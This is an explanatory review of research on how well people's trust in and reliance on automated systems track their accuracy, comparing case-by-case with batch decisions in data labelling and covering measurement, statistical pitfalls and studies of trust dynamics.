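# Trust in automated systems when decisions are made one at a time or in groups

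## What does it mean for trust to match a system's performance?

Researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction study trust in automation. The topic took shape in the 1980s, when computer programs began to advise people on complex decisions. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, trace two worries to that decade: people accepted computer advice that was plainly wrong, and operators ignored control systems that were right. A narrower question is whether a person trusts the same system differently when deciding cases one by one than when deciding many at once.

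At a help desk, an employee might sort customer messages into two topics, billing and delivery, with a program suggesting a topic for each message. In a case-by-case decision, the employee sees one message with its suggestion and accepts or changes it. In a grouped decision, or batch decision, the employee sees ten messages that the program has sorted under "billing" on one screen and accepts or rejects all ten with one click. A batch is flawed if even one of the ten belongs under "delivery". The program makes errors at the same rate in both cases, and only the decision format, the way decisions are arranged for the user, differs.

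People label data for a living, often to train machine learning models. In *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling Through an AI Assisted Interface*, Desmond and colleagues (2021) built an assistant that predicts the most probable labels for each example. Another 2021 experiment compared labelling one at a time with labelling in batches.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

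Most researchers define trust as a person's attitude that a system will help them reach their goal when the outcome is uncertain. The definition comes from a 2004 paper by John Lee and Katrina See, and *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) adopts it for a survey of 96 studies. Uncertainty is essential to the definition because an employee who already knows the right topic of every message does not need to trust the program.

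Reliance is the employee's behavior, which researchers measure by how often the employee follows the program's suggestions. Overreliance means following a wrong suggestion, and underreliance means rejecting a correct one. Because both happen case by case, an employee can overrely on the program for one message and underrely on it for the next without any change in attitude. Trust is that attitude, and trust calibration is how well it matches the program's actual performance.

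Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. The one in *It makes you think* (2025) has twelve statements, such as "I can trust the system", and people rate how strongly they feel each one. Five of the statements express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive". McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, tested a widely used twelve-item scale and found it sound, though too long for settings that need frequent measurement. To follow trust through thirty decisions in a row, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, asked people after each decision how much they trusted the AI to help them with the task, from 0 to 10. A single question is short enough to repeat this often, but Wischnewski and colleagues consider improvised single questions less reliable than validated scales.

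Inferring people's trust from their behavior is unreliable, although some researchers take this simpler approach. As Wischnewski and colleagues point out, people may follow a system just to reduce their workload. For example, an employee with forty messages left before lunch may accept every suggestion from a program they think poorly of.

People's opinion of a system does not always match how much they rely on it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues had students discuss five reasoning questions with a chatbot and told them the right answer after each one. For some students, the chatbot argued for the wrong answer on the first four questions. Those students later rated their likelihood of following its advice in real life at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them switched to its answer on the fifth question. Some of that switching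 was guesswork, since the students had felt unsure about the fifth question, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. Even so, 61% is higher than a rating of 2.5 would suggest. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) also doubted the competence of AI systems but relied on them anyway, partly for social reasons. According to Mehrotra and colleagues, Bauhs and Cooke found in 1994 that information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but barely changed their willingness to take its advice.

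Trust is still related to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), trust questionnaire scores correlated moderately (r = 0.425) with following the AI's recommendation, leaving about four-fifths of the variation in following unexplained. Srinivasan and Thomason report much higher correlations, from 0.80 to 0.95, between trust and switching to the AI's answer. However, they first pooled all decisions made at the same trust level, which averages away differences between people, so the two results are compatible. The pattern in their data still matters in practice. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

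It makes sense to measure both, as *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) recommends, and where possible to record whether people accept, reject or check advice rather than only what they intend to do.

### Counting reliance: ten decisions

Suppose the employee sorts ten messages one at a time. For each message, the employee gives an answer, sees the program's suggestion, and then gives a final answer. Because there are only two topics, whenever the employee and the program disagree, one is right and the other is wrong. The results in this example are invented.

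| Message | Employee's first answer | Program's suggestion | Employee's final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | agreed from the start |
| 2 | right | right | right | agreed from the start |
| 3 | right | right | right | agreed from the start |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | wrong | agreed from the start |
| 5 | wrong | right | right | switched |
| 6 | wrong | right | right | switched |
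| 7 | wrong | right | right | switched |
| 8 | wrong | right | wrong | kept own answer (underreliance) |
| 9 | right | wrong | wrong | switched (overreliance) |
| 10 | right | wrong | right | kept own answer |

Four common measures are agreement, switching, overreliance and underreliance. The formulas for agreement and switching follow *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies. The formulas for overreliance and underreliance follow Srinivasan and Thomason, who count only cases of initial disagreement.

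| Measure | Formula | In the ten decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | final answers that match the system ÷ all decisions | 8 ÷ 10 = 80% |
| Switch rate | switches to the system's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 4 ÷ 6 = 67% |
| Overreliance | switches to a wrong suggestion ÷ initial disagreements where the system was wrong | 1 ÷ 2 = 50% |
| Underreliance | refusals of a right suggestion ÷ initial disagreements where the system was right | 1 ÷ 4 = 25% |

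The agreement rate looks high partly because the employee and the program had the same answer to messages 1 to 4 before the employee saw any suggestion. Those messages give no evidence of reliance, and the switch rate leaves them out. But neither rate depends on who was right. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) illustrates this with a system that is right two-thirds of the time and a person who follows it two-thirds of the time. If the person overrides the system only when it is wrong, every final answer is right. If all the overrides fall on right suggestions, only a third of the final answers are right, even though the amount of reliance is the same.

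Overreliance has a problem of its own, which is that researchers divide by different things. The same ten decisions give all of these figures:

- 50%, if one divides by the disagreements in which the program was wrong, as Srinivasan and Thomason do;
- 17% (1 of 6), if one divides by all disagreements, as in the formula that Raees and Papangelis print;
- 20% (1 of 5), if one divides by all the messages that the employee first got right, as in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI advice;
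- 67% (2 of 3), if one takes all wrong suggestions and also counts message 4, where the employee and the program shared the error.

A reader who compares percentages from two studies without checking the denominator can easily be off by a factor of three or four. Raees and Papangelis found no settled convention for which denominator to use.

Batches make the counting even harder. If ten messages arrive with the suggestions already attached, the employee gives no first answer, so a researcher cannot compute a switch rate and can measure only agreement. If a single click covers the whole batch, and nine suggestions are right and one is wrong, the employee must either overrely once by accepting the batch or underrely nine times by rejecting it.

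### When trust tracks performance

Showing that trust tracks performance requires an experiment in which performance varies. Researchers usually give some people a good system and others a poor one, keep everything else the same, and compare their trust afterwards. Trust tracks performance if users of the good system trust it more, by a larger margin than chance would produce. Showing that a feature raises trust is not enough, because without knowing how good the system is, nobody can judge whether the extra trust is deserved. For this reason, Wischnewski and colleagues' survey excluded studies that only compared trust with and without an explanation.

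This is the most common test in their survey, and they acknowledge its weakness, which is that it is relative. If people rate a program with 90% accuracy at 6.0 out of 7 and one with 60% accuracy at 5.5, they can tell the two apart, but they may still trust the weaker one far too much. The comparison cannot reveal this because no one has established what score would be appropriate for a 60% program. A few studies set an absolute standard by working out the ideal behaviour in advance. In one by Jensen and colleagues, people could check images for dangerous vehicles themselves or delegate them to an automated aid. Given the aid's reliability, the researchers could class delegating 18 images as too much trust and delegating 10 as too little. This standard is firmer, but it applies to reliance, which is a behaviour and can differ from people's attitudes, as described above.

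### Two systems, two formats

To find out whether grouping changes how well trust tracks performance, an experiment has to vary both things at once: a good or a poor system, and single or grouped decisions. That makes four conditions. Here are invented average trust scores, from 1 to 7, for one possible outcome:

| | One at a time | In batches |
|---|---|---|
| Good system | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Poor system | 3.5 | 2.5 |

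Grouping decisions lowers trust in each system by one point. People like the batch format less, or feel less sure of themselves in it, but they still trust the good system two points more than the other, so their trust tracks performance as well in batches as it does for single decisions. Statisticians call this kind of overall drop a main effect.

Now a different outcome:

| | One at a time | In batches |
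|---|---|---|
| Good system | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| Poor system | 3.5 | 3.4 |

The batch column still averages 3.5, so the averages show the same one-point drop as before. But trust in the good system has fallen by nearly two points and trust in the poor one by almost nothing, so the good system's lead has shrunk from 2.0 to 0.2. People working in batches hardly distinguish the two systems. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of the other. Its size is a difference of differences, here 2.0 minus 0.2, or 1.8 points.

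A later experiment by Jones and colleagues contains a real interaction, with feedback in the place of decision format and reliance in the place of trust. Students who learned the right answer after each conversation later followed a chatbot with a perfect record 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Among students who got no such feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. The lead of the good chatbot went from 46 points to minus 10, and the 10-point reversal was small enough to be chance. (On that last question both chatbots argued for a wrong answer, so every student who followed was overrelying. A good track record can mislead too.)

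To claim that people calibrate their trust in single decisions but not in batches, researchers need to test the interaction, meaning whether the difference in trust between good and poor systems depends on the format. They often skip this test and compare the results of separate tests instead. Finding a significant difference in one format and none in the other does not show that the formats differ. *Venn Diagrams May Indicate Erroneous Statistical Reasoning in Transcriptomics*, an article on gene studies, illustrates why with two p-values, which measure how easily chance alone could produce a result. With a threshold of 0.01, a p-value of 0.009 is significant and one of 0.011 is not, although the two results are practically the same. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* examined studies that could have tested whether a treatment affects the sexes differently,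 and found that only 29% had tested the interaction.

### What "group" can mean

Research on automation uses the word "group" for several quite different situations, and a finding about one need not hold for another.

A "grouped decision" here means one person deciding many cases at once, like the help-desk employee with a batch of ten. In *Reliance and Automation for Human-AI Collaborative Data Labeling Conflict Resolution*, Brachman, Ashktorab and colleagues (2022) studied a case in which a single user could automatically settle whole groups of disagreements among human labellers.

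One person may also supervise many machines, such as a set of drones or gauges. Even when cases come up one at a time, a fault in one machine may affect the operator's trust in the others. Psychologists call it system-wide trust when the operator treats the set as a unit, so that one faulty gauge lowers trust in all of them, and component-specific trust when the operator judges each gauge by its own record.

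Several people may also decide together, as the teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* did when they debated whether to give up their answer for the AI's. Here the group is made up of people, who may be deciding only one question. Any change in their trust could come from discussion, seniority or a wish to agree, none of which affects an employee working through a batch alone. The two situations can overlap, as when two employees go through the same ten messages together. If their trust fell, an experimenter would have to vary the number of people and the number of messages separately to learn which was responsible.

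## What happened when people labelled data one item at a time or in batches?

In 2021 Zahra Ashktorab and colleagues at IBM Research published *AI-Assisted Human Labeling*, an experiment comparing an interface for labelling data in batches with one that showed a single record at a time. They recruited 156 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They wanted to know how batching affected accuracy and speed, how the AI's quality affected overreliance on it, and what might reduce that overreliance.

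The paper's abstract describes these comparisons but leaves the results to the body of the paper. It contains no figures for accuracy, time or overreliance, and it does not mention trust. The abstract therefore can't establish whether people's trust varied with the AI's quality only in single-item labelling, or whether batching lowered trust in the better AI. How much an experiment of this kind could show depends on how the system forms its batches, what people can change in them, and how many people work in each condition.

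### How a labelling system forms batches

*AI Assisted Data Labeling with Interactive Auto Label* describes an IBM system that first picks a representative sample of records for a person to label by hand. It then trains a semi-supervised model, which learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. At the help desk, the employee might label twenty messages, and the system would predict topics for the other thousand. As the employee labels more messages, the system updates its predictions and uses active learning to choose the next messages, picking those it can learn the most from. It also groups records so that the employee can review a group and apply the predicted label to all of it.

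*AI Assisted Data Labeling*, a 2020 demonstration, used a similar sequence. Participants labelled records by hand, then with AI assistance, and finally delegated the remaining records to a virtual assistant. Batch labelling falls somewhere between the last two stages, because the person no longer decides each record but can still reject a group.

Active learning makes it hard to compare trust between single items and batches in everyday use. It often sends people the records for which the program's predictions are least certain, which leaves the easier ones for the batches. An employee might think poorly of the program while labelling single messages and better of it when labelling batches, only because the messages had become easier. An experiment can avoid this by using the same records in both formats.

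In crowdsourcing, "batching" also refers to an older practice, in which an employer puts several records into one paid task to save money. The worker may still label each record separately, whereas in the IBM kind of batching a single decision covers several records.

Designers can also give people more or less control over a batch. In the strictest version, the employee can only accept or reject all ten messages labelled "billing". In a more flexible version, the employee can take out the one message about delivery and accept the other nine. The employee then doesn't have to choose between overrelying once and underrelying nine times, but only if they notice the stray message. A finding about one version may not hold for the other.

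### The earlier study of single records

In an earlier study by the same team, Desmond and colleagues had 54 people label records one at a time with no AI help, weak help or strong help. The assistant recommended a label and narrowed the choice to a shortlist of the most probable labels. Previous research had shown that AI help can make people more accurate at binary decisions, and this study tested whether this held when there were more labels to choose from.

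The assistant made people faster and more accurate, especially when they found the right label on the shortlist. The shortlist helps after someone rejects a recommendation. An employee who rejects "billing" when there are only two topics knows the answer must be "delivery", but if there are fifty topics, the employee has 49 left to search. A shortlist of five makes disagreeing with the program much less work, as long as the right label is on it.

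Batching can make it more work to disagree with the system, because an employee who rejects a batch of ten may have to label all ten by hand. The good results with single records therefore do not necessarily carry over to batches.

The study was also small, with 54 people in three conditions, or an average of 18 per condition. Groups of that size can reliably reveal only large differences, of roughly one standard deviation (the typical distance of individual scores from their average).

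### Reading accuracy and time together

Accuracy and time are the obvious measures of a labelling tool, but in a batch experiment neither is easy to interpret alone.

Suppose people working without help label 85% of messages correctly, and the AI is right 90% of the time. Someone who accepts every batch of its labels without reading them will reach 90%, so batching appears to have improved the work even though this person contributed nothing. If the AI is right only 60% of the time, the same habit lowers accuracy to 60%. Varying the quality of the AI is therefore useful because it exposes careless acceptance that would be nearly invisible with a good system alone.

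Time helps to separate careful from careless work. Suppose reading a message takes four seconds and choosing a label takes two. Labelling ten messages one at a time then takes 60 seconds. An employee who reads all ten in a batch and labels them with one click needs 42 seconds, which saves 30%. An employee who finishes the batch in 15 seconds has probably read only three or four messages. Similar messages are quicker to read together, so no exact time separates careful from careless work. But past a certain point, any further saving must come from reading less, so a very large gain in speed is a reason to look for overreliance.

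### Safeguards against overreliance

As one safeguard, Ashktorab and colleagues appear to have reminded people that their work matters. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), a paper on second opinions in AI-assisted decisions, cites their experiment as an example of telling people how important their decisions are. It lists this alongside explaining the AI's reasoning and making people deliberate, and notes that such methods have had mixed results. The citation does not show how well the reminder worked with batches.

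A reminder could help because trust matters only when something is at stake. Wischnewski and colleagues suggest that low-risk tasks, such as classifying images of plants and animals, may not elicit trust well. A crowd worker who mislabels a customer message will probably never learn of any harm. A reminder supplies some of the missing stakes, as some experimenters have done by paying people for good performance.

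Higher stakes may also change trust directly. Wischnewski and colleagues cite one study, by Chen and colleagues, in which people found a system less trustworthy when its errors had more severe consequences, and another, by Yin and colleagues, in which the stakes made no difference. If Chen's result applies to labelling, a reminder could make people suspicious of good and poor systems alike. Here are invented figures for such a case:

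| | Without a reminder | With a reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed batches accepted | 40% | 20% |
| Correct batches rejected | 10% | 30% |

The reminder halves overreliance but triples the rejection of correct batches, so people become more cautious without getting better at telling good batches from bad. Measuring only overreliance would make the reminder look like a success. Testing a safeguard properly requires both correct and incorrect batches, and preferably both a good and a poor system.

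Making people correct the errors they flag is a safeguard that can backfire. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment on checking labels suggested by an AI, people who had to do this became less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions, presumably because every error they reported meant more work. The experiment did not test batches, but a batch interface that makes people relabel whatever they reject could create the same incentive on a larger scale. Letting them remove a single message with one click would take less work.

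Financial incentives had no consistent effect in *Bias in the Loop*. People's attitudes towards AI were the strongest predictor of how well they did, and sceptical participants detected errors more reliably than enthusiastic ones. If a study compares formats and the people assigned to batches happen to be more sceptical than those labelling one item at a time, they may trust the AI less and catch more of its errors for reasons unrelated to batching. Random assignment makes a large imbalance unlikely, but it offers less protection in small groups, so researchers should measure attitudes before the task begins.

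### How much 156 people can reveal

A sample of 156 participants is ordinary for this field. The online studies in the survey by Wischnewski and colleagues had 232 participants on average, with a range from 9 to 1,224. The number of people in each condition matters more. If each person works in only one condition, an even split gives 39 people per condition in the basic four-condition design. Adding a safeguard as a third kind of interface makes six conditions, with 26 people in each.

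The next table lists the smallest differences in trust that we could detect in such groups four times out of five, at the 5% significance threshold. It assumes a seven-point scale on which individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 points.

| | 39 people per condition | 26 people per condition |
|---|---|---|
| Good versus poor AI, within one format | 0.8 points | 0.9 points |
| Interaction between AI quality and format | 1.1 points | 1.3 points |

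The interaction is harder to detect because it combines four uncertain averages instead of two. An interaction of 1.1 points is large. For example, people who label single records might trust the good AI 1.1 points more than the poor one, while people who label batches trust the two equally.

A milder effect would be easy to misread. Suppose the good AI's true lead in trust is 1.0 point with single records and 0.5 points in batches, so trust follows quality in both formats but less strongly in batches. With 39 people per condition, the lead would be significant about 96% of the time for single records and about 45% of the time for batches. Roughly half of such experiments would therefore find a significant lead for single records but not for batches, which could lead an experimenter to conclude wrongly that trust follows quality only in single-item labelling. A direct test of the interaction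 would be significant only about a quarter of the time, and its estimated size would have a margin of error of about 0.75 points in either direction.

Having each person try several conditions can make results more precise, because people differ in how much they trust automation in general. But someone who has just worked in batches with a poor AI may be suspicious of the next system. Of the 96 papers in the survey, 49 used separate groups, 25 put everyone through all conditions, and 22 mixed the two.

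### Good suggestions in bad groups

Batching adds something that single-item labelling does not have, namely the grouping itself. Two systems can be right equally often and still produce very different batches. Take 100 messages, of which the program has labelled 90 correctly, in ten batches of ten:

| | All errors in one batch | One error in every batch |
|---|---|---|
| Batches without errors | 9 | 0 |
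| Wrong labels if the employee accepts everything | 10 | 10 |
| Correct labels lost if the employee rejects every flawed batch | 0 | 90 |

In the first arrangement, the employee can reject one batch and accept the rest. In the second, every batch is flawed, so an employee who can only accept or reject whole batches has no good option. The program is 90% accurate in both, but the employee could reasonably find it much less useful in the second.

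Actual systems probably fall in between. A program that misreads one message is likely to misread others like it, so grouping similar messages should put some of the errors together. Grouping also makes a stray message easier to spot, such as a question about a parcel among nine complaints about an invoice. Neither advantage holds if the messages are grouped poorly.

When one model both predicts the labels and forms the groups, replacing it with a worse model changes the labels and the grouping in the batch format, but only the labels in the single format. If trust behaved differently in batches, the reason could be either the poor grouping or the use of a single action for ten records. An experimenter can separate the two by keeping the groups fixed and varying only how many of the suggested labels are wrong.

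A third interface could separate the effect of seeing ten messages together from the effect of deciding on them together. It would show all ten on one screen, with a separate button for each. If trust fell there too, the cause would be the crowded display or the comparison between messages. If trust fell only when one button covered all ten, the cause would more likely be the grouped decision.

### Exposure and the timing of the questions

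An experimenter who compares the two formats must also choose whether to keep the number of messages or the number of decisions equal, since it is impossible to do both. If everyone labels 100 messages, people working singly make 100 decisions and people with batches of ten make ten. If everyone makes ten decisions, people working in batches see ten times as many messages, and so ten times as many of the program's errors. Keeping the number of messages equal is closer to real work, in which an employee has a fixed pile to get through, but it gives people in the batch format far fewer separate occasions to judge the program.

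This is more serious when the session is short. According to several studies that Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed, trust tends to develop gradually, and early experiences affect it strongly. An employee may still be forming a first impression after ten decisions but will have had time to revise it after a hundred, so a difference in trust between the formats might shrink over a week of use.

In 2023 Zhang, Tong and colleagues pointed out in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* that typical experiments put people through long series of decisions, which may make them complacent. They compared several study designs and found some signs that the common ones do encourage overreliance. Labelling items one at a time is such a series. If 100 single decisions tire people and ten batches do not, single-item labelling could show more overreliance for a reason that has little to do with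 the AI. Batches could also show more overreliance, since a screen of ten messages may be more tiring than a screen of one.

One study in the survey found that ratings collected during the interaction reflected trust better than a rating at the end. In a batch experiment, participants answering a final questionnaire could give too much weight to the last batch, especially if it was flawed. Asking a short question about trust after every ten messages, in both formats, would let researchers compare trust after the same amount of evidence.

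### Crowd workers and a single task

All but one of the online studies of trust in the survey recruited crowd workers through platforms such as Mechanical Turk. Crowd workers are better suited to labelling than to many other tasks studied, because they often label data for pay. Students who play airport baggage screeners, for example, are doing a job that isn't theirs.

Crowd workers are less suitable as stand-ins for specialists. A nurse who labels medical notes or a lawyer who sorts contracts can recognise errors that a crowd worker would miss, and will be more concerned about them. One study in the survey found experts generally less willing than lay people to rely on automation. Crowd workers paid per task also have more reason to hurry than salaried employees, because working faster raises their hourly earnings. This makes accepting a whole batch attractive whatever they think of the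 AI.

The result also comes from a single labelling task, so we can't tell how widely it applies. Ten short customer messages fit on one screen, where an employee can check them at a glance, but ten contracts are too long for that. Batching could save time safely with the messages, but with the contracts it could lead the employee to approve the system's decisions without checking them.

### The follow-up on disagreements between labellers

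In their next experiment on grouped decisions, Brachman and colleagues turned to conflicting labels. Employers often have several people label the same record, and when the labels conflict, someone must choose between them. The common method is to take the majority's label, which is often right. The team envisioned a system in which an AI helps find the cases where the majority is wrong and the user can settle conflicts in groups. They tested how 144 Mechanical Turk workers relied on the labellers, the AI and the automated settlement of groups.

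Suppose three people have labelled each of twelve messages, and two of the three chose "billing" every time. A user can apply the majority rule to the whole group in one action. If the AI puts four of the messages under "delivery", the user has to decide whether to believe the AI or the people, and whether the disagreement is serious enough to open the group and read the messages.

This setup is closer to many real workplaces than one person using one program, but it does not replicate the batching experiment. Users also had the labellers' answers to consider, and could reject the AI's advice and go with the majority without doing any labelling. A rejection could therefore reflect low trust in the AI or high trust in the labellers. The study also focused on reliance, so its results can't show whether trust fell. No one seems to have published a repeat of the original comparison, which measured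 trust in a good and a poor AI, each with single records and with batches.

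## How closely does trust follow performance when people decide case by case?

When people decide one case at a time and learn the right answer each time, they can repeatedly check the system's accuracy. If trust follows accuracy in any setting, it should in this one. *Trust and Reliance Based on System Accuracy* (Yu, Taib and colleagues, 2016) tested this directly at Data61, the digital research arm of Australia's national science agency.

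### Four monitors, 30 glasses each

Twenty-two people, mostly university students, inspected drinking glasses on a simulated production line. Before deciding about each glass, they saw only a warning light, which came on when an automatic quality monitor classed the glass as faulty. They then passed or examined the glass, saw its actual condition, gained or lost an imaginary $100, and rated their trust in the monitor from 1 to 7. Everyone used four monitors, for 30 glasses each, and knew when the monitor changed. The first was always right. The other three came in random order and were right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time.

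The researchers left out one participant who gave only extreme ratings. They rescaled each remaining participant's ratings so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. Trust in the three imperfect monitors began at about 0.6 and then diverged.

| Monitor's accuracy | How average trust developed | Average rank (4 = most trusted) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | reached 1 after 13 glasses and stayed there | 3.8 |
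| 90% | levelled off fairly high from about the 19th glass | 2.9 |
| 80% | held steady, then rose slightly from the 15th glass | 2.0 |
| 70% | began to fall before the tenth glass and sank to 0.33 | 1.3 |

By the last five glasses, average trust was higher for more accurate monitors. Participants clearly trusted the 70% monitor less than each of the others, but they did not reliably trust the 100% monitor more than the 90% one, or the 90% monitor more than the 80% one.

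The curves show only relative trust, because each person's ratings were rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Someone whose ratings ran only from 5 to 7 gets the same range as someone who used the whole scale, so a score of 0.33 does not mean a third of full trust. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people trusted the 70% monitor too much. Everyone also started with a flawless monitor, which may have made the later ones look worse than they would have on their own.

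Reliance varied much less than trust. Participants followed the monitors more than 90% of the time throughout, and ended at between 95% and 98% for the three more accurate monitors. Reliance fell only for the 70% monitor. Yu and colleagues inferred that people have a threshold of acceptable accuracy between 70% and 80%. They tested no monitor in that range, so the threshold can't be located more exactly from this experiment.

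A system below the threshold can still be useful. Participants had no information except the light, and even the 70% monitor was more accurate than guessing, so their best policy was to follow all four monitors every time. Someone who overrides the 70% monitor at random on a tenth of the glasses can expect to get 66% right instead of 70%, and most of those overrides are underreliance.

Participants also differed in ways the averages don't show. Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues (2018), in *Do I Trust a Machine?*, sorted them into two groups by their final trust ratings. For 13 people, final trust in the three imperfect monitors ranged from 0.08 to 0.73. For the other eight, it ranged from 0.70 to 0.94 and did not follow the order of the monitors' accuracy. Sorting people by trust guarantees some difference in trust, but the groups also differed in reliance, which was not used to sort them. The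 13 relied less on the 70% monitor than on the perfect one, while the eight relied on all four about equally. Trust therefore tended to follow accuracy among about three-fifths of the participants.

### Failures move trust more than successes

In *User Trust Dynamics* (2017), Yu, Conway and colleagues examined how trust changed from one glass to the next. The participants seem to be the same 21 people, since a key test result is identical, so the three publications amount to one experiment.

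A single failure lowered trust by 0.17 on average, two in a row by 0.32 and three in a row by 0.58. Successes raised it much less, by 0.203 after four in a row and 0.205 after five, so the gains had practically stopped. The researchers concluded that trust is easier to destroy than to build, and that each further failure lowers it more than the one before. The second conclusion is weakly supported. In their figures, the second failure lowered trust by 0.15, slightly less than the first, and only the third lowered it more, by 0.26. Runs of three failures were also rare. At these error rates, chance would produce only about 15 to 20 among all the participants, mostly with the 70% monitor.

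Other studies have found the same basic asymmetry. In *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration*, people worked with a robot on five batteries. Trust in a reliable robot rose from the first battery to the last, but only the first step brought a significant gain on its own. When the robot was unreliable, most steps brought a significant loss. *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust* concerns displays that automated vehicles use to signal to pedestrians. Pedestrians' average trust rose from 4.75 to 5.32 after they had seen the display work, then fell to 4.04 after they had also seen it malfunction.

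This may look like a bias against machines, but someone who was learning a system's accuracy perfectly sensibly would react in much the same way. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, compare several models of such learning. One of them, the delta rule, fits in a line:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

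The outcome is 1 if the system was right and 0 if it was wrong. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a current estimate of 0.90, a success raises the estimate to 0.91 and a failure lowers it to 0.81, so a failure moves the estimate nine times as far. But a system that is right 90% of the time succeeds nine times as often as it fails, so the gains and losses cancel out and the estimate stays around the true figure. People can therefore react strongly to a failure and still be well calibrated, as long as the system is usually right.

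The rule does not fully explain the glass experiment. It implies that each failure in a run lowers trust slightly less than the last, because the estimate has less far to fall. If the steep drop after a third failure is real, people were no longer following the rule by then, perhaps because they had concluded that the monitor was broken.

Yu and colleagues also found that trust changed less as people gained experience. A failure late in the 30 glasses reduced trust less than an early one, and from about the 19th glass people adjusted their trust only slightly. The researchers advise designers to wait until then to measure trust. These small adjustments did no harm in their experiment because each monitor's accuracy stayed the same.

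### When reliability changes along the way

Heather Neyedli's laboratory at Dalhousie University studied what happens when an automated aid's accuracy changes. Participants judged whether each image contained more blue or orange, and the aid recommended an answer. Over 300 images, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other.

In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (2024), Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues reported that trust fell both in the group whose aid got worse and in the group whose aid improved from useless to perfect. In a second experiment, trust rose when the aid improved from 70% to 100% reliability. The researchers concluded that trust is hard to recover once people have used a poor system, and that people should start working with a system only when it is reliable enough.

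In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) had participants give their own answer before they saw the recommendation, which let the researchers calculate how often people switched. Among the 80 people in the analysis, trust did not differ between the groups and did not change over the six blocks of 50 images. The switch rate, however, drifted up as the aid became more reliable and down as it became less reliable. Neither trend was significant alone, but the interaction was.

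The accuracy of people's final answers also followed the aid's reliability, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because accuracy can follow reliability even when people's behaviour doesn't change. Suppose someone working alone is right on 70% of the images, and accepts the aid's answer in half of all disagreements, whatever its quality. They would be right on 85% of the images with a perfect aid and 60% with an aid that is right half the time.

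Participants in these experiments did not learn the right answers, which could explain why their trust did not follow performance. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, therefore showed people the true answer after every image. One group's aid started out perfect but was no better than chance by the last block, while the other group's aid started at 50% accuracy and ended perfect. Trust did not detectably change in either group over the 300 images, although the researchers had expected it to follow performance. The group that started with a perfect aid trusted its aid more overall than the other group did. If that gap lasted until the last block, as the lack of detectable change suggests, people trusted the worse aid more.

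The experiments that Strickland and colleagues reanalysed also gave feedback after every case, but had a different result. Students classified ships into six types, saw an automated recommendation, learned the right answer, and then estimated the chance that the next recommendation would be correct. The automation's reliability shifted without warning by 15 to 60 percentage points. On average, the estimates moved towards the true figure but never fully caught up with it. The latest outcome had a particularly large effect on the estimates.

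Part of the contrast may come from the questions people were asked. The students saw the feedback and, on the same screen, judged how likely the next recommendation was to be right. Holland and Neyedli's participants rated a general statement, "I can trust the automated system", after every tenth image. People can know that a system has recently performed badly without changing their general opinion of it. The changes also differed in size, with the colour aid moving in steps of 10 points and some of the shifts in the ship task being far larger.

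### When nobody reveals the right answer

Outside the laboratory, the right answer often comes late or never. Three studies from 2026 show what happens to trust then.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with recommendations from an AI. The instructions stated that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. The researchers had actually set its recommendations by hand, making them correct for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the sound also did not match the picture on the screen, which served as an extra clue. The published procedure includes no step where participants learned the correct diagnosis.

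Average trust fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. The decline was statistically significant, so trust did follow performance in relative terms, but in absolute terms the drop was small. At the end, the average participant was neutral about a system that was wrong every time. Participants' accuracy with the AI's help fell from 81% to 58%. In answer to an open question afterwards, six of the 48 mentioned that the system had become less reliable, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes.

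Participants did lose confidence in themselves. Half of them gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and their confidence in these first diagnoses fell across the four blocks even though their accuracy stayed level. Schlicker and colleagues cautiously suggest that the advertised 96% led people to attribute disagreements with the AI to their own mistakes. Tiredness may also have contributed, because the blocks always came in the same order. The malfunction was faster and more complete than most real ones, but a slower, milder fault would presumably be even harder to spot.

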